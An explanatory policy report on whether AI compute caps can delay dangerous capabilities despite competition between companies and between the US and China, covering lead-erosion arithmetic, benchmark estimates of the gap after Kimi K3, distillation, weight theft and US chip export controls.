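# Whether the time bought by AI compute caps survives competition between companies and countries

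## What a compute cap buys and how competition uses it up

A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may use to train AI models, do AI research, or run finished models. Its proponents want to delay dangerous capabilities long enough for safety research, security and regulation to catch up. The delay is useful only while the capped developer stays ahead of uncapped rivals, because a rival that reaches the same capability first will have built the dangerous system anyway. The value of a cap therefore depends on competition among AI companies and between the United States and China, the two countries that produce the frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

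By 2026, executives and researchers at the leading companies were describing this bind themselves, as a race they could not safely slow on their own (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Experts in Fortune (2026) gave the usual reason: a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much ground it would lose, and how quickly.

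### What a cap can limit

In AI, "compute" means computing power, which requires specialized chips, data centers to house them and electricity to run them. FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines FLOP, or floating-point operations, as the number of calculations that go into a training run, and FLOPS (also written FLOP/s) as the number a machine performs each second.

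Regulators like compute because it is physical and scarce. In *How to not build AGI*, part of the 2025 Future of Life Institute essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of those chips. A hundred thousand chips are also much harder to move across borders than software.

A cap can apply at three places. The most familiar is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP. No existing law is that strict, and the EU's AI Act applies extra rules above 10^25 FLOP but does not prohibit larger runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as covering only training. That leaves a gap, because a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model use more compute on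 each task. In an example from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual running compute might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. This probably does not work without limit, according to the same paper, because the gains level off until researchers find ways to use the additional compute.

A cap on all research compute would cover more than a cap on training runs. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts final training runs at only about 10 percent of a company's research and development compute, a figure that rests mainly on one estimate for one lab in one year. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts, which produce most improvements in algorithms. The post therefore recommends a yearly limit on all research compute, with a training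 cap as a backstop. The broader limit is harder to enforce because research consists of many small jobs, and a company could record some of them as serving customers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes between limiting the number of operations per period, which a company could use up in one burst, and limiting the hardware it may use, which restricts how fast it can compute.

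Finally, a cap can limit how fast finished models run. Aguirre suggests a maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s per AI system, enforced partly by a "speed limit" in the chips. Running speed affects the pace of development as well as deployment, because AI models do a growing share of AI research.

A rate cap makes work take longer but doesn't limit the total. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system needs 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations. At half that rate, the same job takes 231 days. Over a full year at the original rate, the system performs roughly 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the proposed training limit. Capping each system's rate may not even slow the work as a whole. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that several systems can work in parallel, and that one can store intermediate results for another to pick up later. To limit total work, a regulator would have to add a compute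 budget or limit the number of systems.

### Lead, slack and bought time

Here, a lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. The analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, the number of months since the leader had the rival's present capability, because it requires no forecast. The two gaps are equal only if the rival takes as long as the leader did to advance from the rival's present capability to the leader's.

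Bought time is how much later a given capability arrives because of a cap or pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures the effect of slower compute growth as this kind of delay. Slack is the calendar time a leader can stay capped before the nearest uncapped rival catches up. A leader that runs at half speed for ten months uses ten months of slack and gets five months of bought time.

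In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls it "burning a lead" when a developer deliberately uses up its lead on safety work. A single cautious developer can do this without anyone's agreement. But Carlsmith notes that the developer has only as much time as its lead provides, which might not be much in a close race.

How quickly the lead shrinks depends on where the rival's progress comes from. Some comes from its own research. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, devised new training and model-design methods while working with far less compute than American labs. A rival can also copy from published papers, from the behavior of released products, or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly ideas spread. A small academic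 team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. Finally, a rival can steal. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes American companies as far from secure against a foreign state, so that China might obtain a new capability right after they do.

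Not all of this movement of ideas and staff narrows the gap. Epoch AI observes that it runs in both directions, and that if a trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. For a compute cap, the relevant quantity is how much of the rival's progress would disappear if the leader slowed down.

### A simple model of erosion

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Measure capability in months of progress at full, uncapped speed. The leader is L months ahead and, under the cap, moves at speed s, where 1 means uncapped and 0 means a full stop. Let d be the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader. The rival has no cap of its own, but it loses speed as the leader does:

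rival's speed = 1 − d(1 − s)

Subtract the leader's speed s, and the gap closes by (1 − s)(1 − d) months of progress per calendar month. Dividing the lead by that rate gives

slack = L / ((1 − s)(1 − d))

During each of those months the leader falls 1 − s months behind its own uncapped schedule. By the time the rival draws level, the accumulated delay is

bought time at parity = L / (1 − d)

The speed s has dropped out. After parity the rival sets the frontier, and the leader's cap delays nobody but the leader.

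The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. This example uses L = 6 months, the middle of that range, and d = 0.5, which matches the one-year catch-up time. If the leader stops completely, the rival drops to half speed and needs 12 months to close the gap, so the leader has 12 months of slack and 12 months of bought time. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival moves at three-quarters speed and gains a quarter of a month each month, so slack doubles to 24 months but bought time is still 12 months.

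Now suppose that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader at all, so d = 0. A full stop gives six months of slack and six months of bought time. Half speed gives twelve months of slack but the same six months of bought time. A domestic competitor one month behind is a worse case.

| Uncapped rival | Lead (months) | Dependent share d | Slack, full stop | Slack, half speed | Bought time at parity |
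|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, half dependent | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Foreign, independent | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Domestic, half dependent | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Domestic, independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The nearest uncapped rival limits how much time a cap can gain. A company with one competitor a month behind at home and another six months behind in China gains at most two months, not the twelve in the first row. If a rule covers every company in the country, only the foreign rows apply, so a unilateral cap on a country can gain several times as much time as a unilateral cap on a company.

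Much also depends on d, which nobody has measured. According to Lawfare, AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, so d is above zero. But Chinese labs have invented methods that some American labs now use, so d is below one. If d were 1, the rival would slow exactly as much as the leader and never catch up. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive takes that possibility seriously and asks whether the United States could set the pace for the whole field without a treaty. The writer concedes that the idea is speculation until someone works out how much of a foreign model's ability comes from American models.

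### Copying that fades as the gap closes

The simple model wrongly assumes that the part of the rival's progress that depends on the leader shrinks as soon as the leader slows. A rival six months behind still has six months of the leader's existing work to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) accounts for this by modeling a rival that advances at a steady pace through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. Copying is therefore fast while the gap is wide and slows as the rival catches up.

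With the same six-month lead and half-dependent rival, Gan's formula has the rival catching up about 8.3 months after a full stop, not 12. For a six-month lead to last a full year, the rival must initially draw about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. That share rises to 94 percent for a four-month lead and falls to 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Anyone who quotes the one-year estimate is therefore assuming that the rival depends heavily on the leader.

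Half speed buys more time than a full stop. In Gan's constant-speed version, a leader that moves at least as fast as the rival's own research never loses its place, and here the two speeds are equal. After two years the gap has shrunk from six months to about 0.8, but the leader is still ahead and has bought 12 months. A full stop would have bought 8.3 months and ended at parity. So the result that the depth of the cap makes no difference to bought time holds only under the cruder assumption. A leader slower than this one is overtaken unless it reaches its goal first, and even a leader that keeps its place has less and less room for a later halt.

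### A cap on both sides

A coordinated cap binds the main rivals at once. If both move at the same speed, the gap between them doesn't close. Two years at half speed delay progress by 12 months, and four years delay it by 24, while the leader stays six months of progress ahead. Competition no longer limits how long the delay can last, though cheating or a collapse of the agreement can still end it.

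A cap slows competitors equally only if they all lose the same amount of speed, and giving everyone the same ceiling does not guarantee that. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP stops a leader who has reached it while a follower at 10^26 keeps climbing. *How to think about slowing AI*, a 2023 contribution to an online debate about pausing AI, raises this objection to ceilings in general, arguing that slowing the leaders more than others is worse than slowing everyone uniformly, and possibly worse than doing nothing.

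### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model treats L as known, but a real leader has to guess it, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. A capped leader might believe it has six months of slack when it has two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models the delay between internal use and release. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it becomes to break a pacing arrangement.

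Development speeds also change. Better models accelerate research, which favors whoever has the most compute to run them on. Chips keep accumulating during a pause. In Gan's calibration, both sides halt and the gap between them stays frozen, but the time a secret defector would need to catch the leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. When a unilateral cap ends, the developer might resume at its old pace or jump part of the way back to where it would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts something in between. A large jump would restore some of the developer's lead but also lose some of the time the cap bought.

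Rivals may not automatically close the gap either. A commenter on the 2023 debate post doubted that other labs always catch up when the leaders stop, since catching up requires attracting talent, gaining experience with very large clusters and persuading manufacturers to supply them. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might respond to an American slowdown by slowing down too. Either could happen, but a leader who relies on these possibilities could lose the lead if others act differently.

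Finally, the value of a month of delay depends on when it falls and how it is used. According to felipecalerof, the months that matter fall in a "critical window", when models are strong enough to make safety experiments informative but not yet dangerous, and a pause that ends before the window opens may add no time inside it. That favors slowing down over stopping, since a leader moving at half speed still gives its researchers progressively stronger systems to study. Leaving the time unused is also risky, because the longer a developer stays near a dangerous capability, the longer thieves have to steal the model. The AI Futures Project thinks some of the time is best spent on preventing such theft, because a country that slows its models while quickly improving its security could end up with a larger lead than if it had raced.

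## Kimi K3 and how far rivals trail the frontier

Any estimate of slack starts from the size of the lead, and in July 2026 a Chinese model cast doubt on the usual estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American executives and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. On July 16 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which immediately ranked first in a popular ranking for web-page coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Other analysts estimated that the same model was five months or more behind.

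### What K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, the previous Chinese flagship. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot put the weights online on July 27. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify an open-weight model like K3. Nobody can recall the files, so every other developer could still start from K3 even if Moonshot joined a compute cap tomorrow.

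Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*. Moonshot chose the tests, and 24 of the 35 covered images or agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None covered hacking, biology or chemistry, the areas that worry safety researchers most.

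Outside testers broadly confirmed the strong results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 on the firm's general index, level with Opus 4.8. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, although it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. The weak results came from tests that Moonshot had left out. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

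The gap was even wider in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest American models took full control of the target about 20 times and K3 never did. But a model can trail badly and already be dangerous, since K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

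Moonshot released its next model, K3.1 Pro, about three months later. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, fourth overall and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3 scored 44 on the same version of the index. (Its July score of 57 came from an earlier version and isn't comparable.) Most of the gain came from agent tasks. The score on a test of command-line work rose from 13 to 67 percent, while the score on research-level physics rose only from 23 to 25 percent. By early December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If Moonshot could repeat its gain of 11 points in 99 days, it would reach the December frontier in a little over three months, but that gain came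 from one round of extra training and may not be repeatable.

### From scores to months

Scores say who is ahead, but a cap needs an answer in months. The most careful public method belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, an approach called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

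p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted these abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured the horizontal distance between them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, the distance was about eight months.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same idea, but it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark as a whole and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI used this index to find that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open models in that period were Chinese, so this is nearly a second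 measurement of how far Chinese models trail.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the difference between the scores of the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
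| Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Best US and Chinese models, 2026 | Stanford | 2.7 percent in score |

Two models can score almost the same on an easy test even when one is many months behind the other. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8 percent of the time. The actual test results show the same pattern. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on a set of competition mathematics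 problems, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on a programming test that CAISI had never published.

Percentages are even less informative for ratings based on head-to-head votes, which work like chess ratings. If two models have ratings near 1,500, a difference of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the higher-rated model roughly 56 percent of the time. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, so adding a thousand points to every rating would shrink the same difference to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast frontier scores are rising, and that rate varies. In Epoch AI's comparison, open models were eight points behind on average, a gap Epoch likens to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that step, yet the open models' average lag was four months.

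The choice of tests explains much of the remaining disagreement. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which included unpublished tests and were fixed before CAISI saw any results. The pattern recurred in June with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both less than three months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Developers can train toward public tests, knowingly or not, more easily than toward tests they have never seen. For planning a cap, the longer estimates are probably the better guide to general ability. They may not hold for each dangerous ability, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 only about four months behind in hacking.

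The gap appears to be narrowing across these figures. At the start of 2025, the British institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and its estimate has since fallen to four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

All of these gaps are backward-looking, but slack depends on the forward-looking gap. Epoch AI's dated scores show that the two can differ by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, 2026. Google had passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, so the backward-looking gap was five months. But GPT-5 had come out on August 7, 2025, with a score of 150, and Moonshot didn't pass it until K2.6, so the forward-looking gap in August was eight and a half months.

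For K3, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to project when it would reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced on April 7 for a restricted group of users. The projected date was March 7, 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own steeper trend would reach that score on December 23, 2026. Both lags are counted from April, so someone deciding in mid-July whether to halt would have had less than eight months left by the first estimate and a little over five by the second.

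### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public gaps are measured between models that companies have released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement, although the February version may not have been the final one. The eleven-month lag grows to more than twelve months if it is counted from that date. The backward-looking estimate for K3 does not depend on Mythos, because it is based only on when American models passed K3's score.

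In July, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models while the legal position on releases was unclear, and predicted that the next generation, including GPT-6, would end talk of parity. Results since then have been mixed. By October, K3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 38 percent on a scientific computing benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 68 percent.

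The gap between public releases understates or overstates the American lead, depending on whether American or Chinese companies hold back finished models for longer. If American companies do, perhaps because they test more for safety, the true lead is longer than it looks. scaling01 thinks safety testing alone could add a month.

A rival may also match the leader on a benchmark and still be slower at building the next model. K3 is probably larger than Opus 4.8 and needs more computation to reach its answers, so the same number of chips can run fewer copies of it to do AI research.

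### The gap between American companies

If one company slows down alone, its nearest uncapped rival is usually another American company. Epoch AI's scores show how long each company took to match the others' public models, so this forward-looking gap can be measured without a forecast. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45 in November 2025. OpenAI passed it after 23 days with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic after 79 days with Claude Opus 4.6. Google retook the lead on February 19, 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.63. OpenAI passed that score in 14 days. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scored slightly lower.

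These leads are very short compared with the eight and a half months Moonshot needed to match GPT-5, and the real ones may be shorter. Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, became available to Anthropic's staff five days after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. If the February version was as strong as the one announced in April, Google's lead over Anthropic in that round lasted less than a week, and Google could not have known that it had ended.

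The scores are also too imprecise to rank the companies with confidence. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) and GPT-5.2 (150.9 to 161.2) are nearly identical. CAISI's tests don't settle the order either. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on CAISI's unpublished programming test, while Opus 4.8, released a month later, scored 61 percent. But Opus 4.8 led 87 to 81 on a well-known public programming test.

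The one-month domestic lead in the earlier calculation was therefore about right, though too long for some pairs of companies. In November 2025, Google led OpenAI by 23 days. OpenAI had presumably done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 Pro appeared, so a full stop at Google couldn't have slowed that model. OpenAI would have needed 46 days to catch up if half of its progress had depended on Google's, but over a few weeks the dependent share is close to zero. The company with the top public score also changed three times between that November and early March, so a company that capped itself might not even have been in the lead.

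On some measures, the nearest rival to Anthropic and OpenAI is Chinese. When K3 came out, only those two companies had models above it on Artificial Analysis' index, and scaling01's trend lines put Google behind the Chinese companies on the same index. By that index, even a rule that bound every American developer would have gained weeks rather than most of a year.

### Distillation

Of the ways a follower can draw on the leader's work, distillation is the most disputed. Suppose a company wants its model to repair software as well as a competitor's stronger one does. It collects a large number of broken programs and sends them to the stronger model through ordinary customer accounts. It saves the replies, including any intermediate steps and commands as well as the finished repair. It then runs each repaired program and discards the replies that didn't work. Finally it trains its own model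 to reproduce the rest, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimizing

loss = −Σ log p(next token | task and earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to the token the stronger model actually wrote. The loss is high wherever the weaker model found that token unlikely, and training pushes it down.

Distillation takes little compute because it starts from good answers the stronger model has already found. A company that trains by trial and error may have to generate hundreds of failed repairs for each good one. Strict distillation also uses the probabilities the stronger model gave to every token it didn't choose, which outside customers normally can't see. In a looser form, as scaling01 points out, a company can let its own model write the answers and use the stronger one only to grade them.

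Evidence that Chinese laboratories do this comes mainly from the companies that say they were copied. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in accusing them, but it also has account records that outsiders lack.

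It's hard to tell from the number of exchanges alone how much they helped. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million of them would total about seven billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a large model's initial training. But later training uses far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, so seven billion tokens from a stronger model could help a lot at that stage.

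scaling01 tried to find the effect in the timing of progress. From about August to October 2025, Chinese companies' scores on Artificial Analysis' index rose faster than American ones, although the American companies had more computing power and better models to help with research. Distillation on a large scale would produce that pattern. So would several other things, as the post concedes. Following is easier than leading, because the frontier shows which directions work. The index rewards skills that are easy to practice for. And the comparison picked out the two fastest Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

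K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder raises distillation, which means training on another model's replies, as a possible reason for its weakness in hacking. American companies block many requests for working attacks, so a rival learning from their models' replies would find few examples to copy. That could explain the weakness, but Moonshot may also have simply put its effort into office work and coding.

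Moonshot AI also did a good deal of original work, which supports the other side of the dispute. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, describes two new design elements, one that changes how the model relates distant parts of a text and another that changes how its layers pass on information. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task, with much more computing power than K3 received at that stage. If that account is right, the 11-point gain came largely from Moonshot's own chips and engineers, and an American halt in July wouldn't have prevented it. But Moonshot doesn't say what graded the trials, and a stronger American model could have done some of the grading.

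This suggests that the dependent share differs by skill and would change during a cap. If the leader stopped improving but kept selling its best model, the rival would still have plenty to copy. The leader could cut off distillation at once by keeping its best model in-house, but it would lose the income from selling it.

### Stolen weights and leaked methods

Theft would do more damage than distillation, because whoever stole the leader's model weights would immediately have its current capability, however many months of research went into it. The weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, a model of K3's size takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a large hard drive and would take a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

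A leader therefore can't treat its slack as fixed. As an illustration, suppose a leader has 12 months of slack and a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing its model. The chance of a theft within the year is 46 percent, and the expected slack falls to about nine months. At 10 percent a month, it falls to about seven. Keeping the model secret from customers stops distillation but doesn't prevent theft by an intruder or a disloyal employee.

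A stolen training method helps a rival more slowly than stolen weights do, but for longer. Weights capture a single model, which becomes outdated as the leader builds better ones. A method can fit in a few pages of notes, and it improves every model the rival builds afterward. Its theft also leaves little trace, because two companies may well arrive at the same idea separately, and an outsider can rarely tell which happened. DW reports that accusations of intellectual property theft already strain relations between the two countries.

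Along with K3's weights, Moonshot published a technical report and three of its tools for training large models, all of which American companies are free to use. A capped American developer could use such methods to recover some speed without additional chips. A rival with stolen weights, however, still needs chips to run the model, and it needs a great many to run thousands of copies for AI research.

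## US chip export controls as a way to lengthen the lead

An export control on AI chips is a compute cap that one country imposes on its rival. Since 2022 the United States has limited the computing power that Chinese developers can obtain, while its own developers may use as much as they can buy. Such a cap slows the rival and lengthens the lead, which gives the leader more room to slow down later without being overtaken. It doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities, since the leader continues at full speed.

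### From the first controls to remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, introduced its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the aim was to starve China's AI and supercomputing industries of high-end chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips when drafting these rules. They also relied on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could avoid by understating the speed. BIS tightened the rules a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

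The US has since tightened its controls and then relaxed them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, which is more powerful than the H20.

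Throughout this time, Chinese companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy. Export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so engineers in Beijing could legally use Nvidia's best processors in a Malaysian data center over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance. After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials began to map how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026).

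Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

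"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed, that many chips would take a little over six months to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's extra rules for large models begin. A frontier developer needs far more computing power. But the threshold applies to each data center, or group of data centers networked to work as one, so a company might rent smaller blocks of chips in several unconnected places. That would suit experiments better than a single large training run.

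Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia within days of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reacting by trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold.

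### How a chip shortage slows a laboratory

A laboratory divides its chips among training runs, experiments and serving customers. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them to serve customers. If it loses 30 percent of its chips and keeps all its customers, the number left for research falls by half, from 6,000 to 3,000.

A laboratory with half the computing power it planned for can train the same model in twice the time, or train a smaller one on schedule. A team that could test twelve design ideas in a month now tests six, and it waits longer for the results before choosing what to try next. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay published in May, stresses the effect on experiments. It argues that better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips, so a shortage of computing power also leads to fewer new methods.

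The closest thing to a measurement is a forecast attributed to Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release remains as large a step as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former pace and fall another half month behind every month. This is the worst case, and Moonshot might respond with smaller upgrades, such as K3.1 Pro, which it released only about three months after K3.

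### Smuggled, rented and homemade computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months, partly because Chinese companies use more computing power than the controls are supposed to allow.

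Smuggling is the best-studied way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China. If China's 10 percent share includes those chips, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power would have been about eleven to one without them.

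Epoch AI used two methods to reach its figure. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI discounted the total for errors in the allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. The detection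 rate alone could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence that restricted chips reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find a larger mismatch for Taiwan, but much of it could arise because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Their price data are better evidence, since servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling.

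Export controls slow a rival somewhat even when chips are smuggled, because smuggling makes them expensive. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Smugglers still find customers at these prices. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes documents obtained by Bloomberg that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with these banned chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

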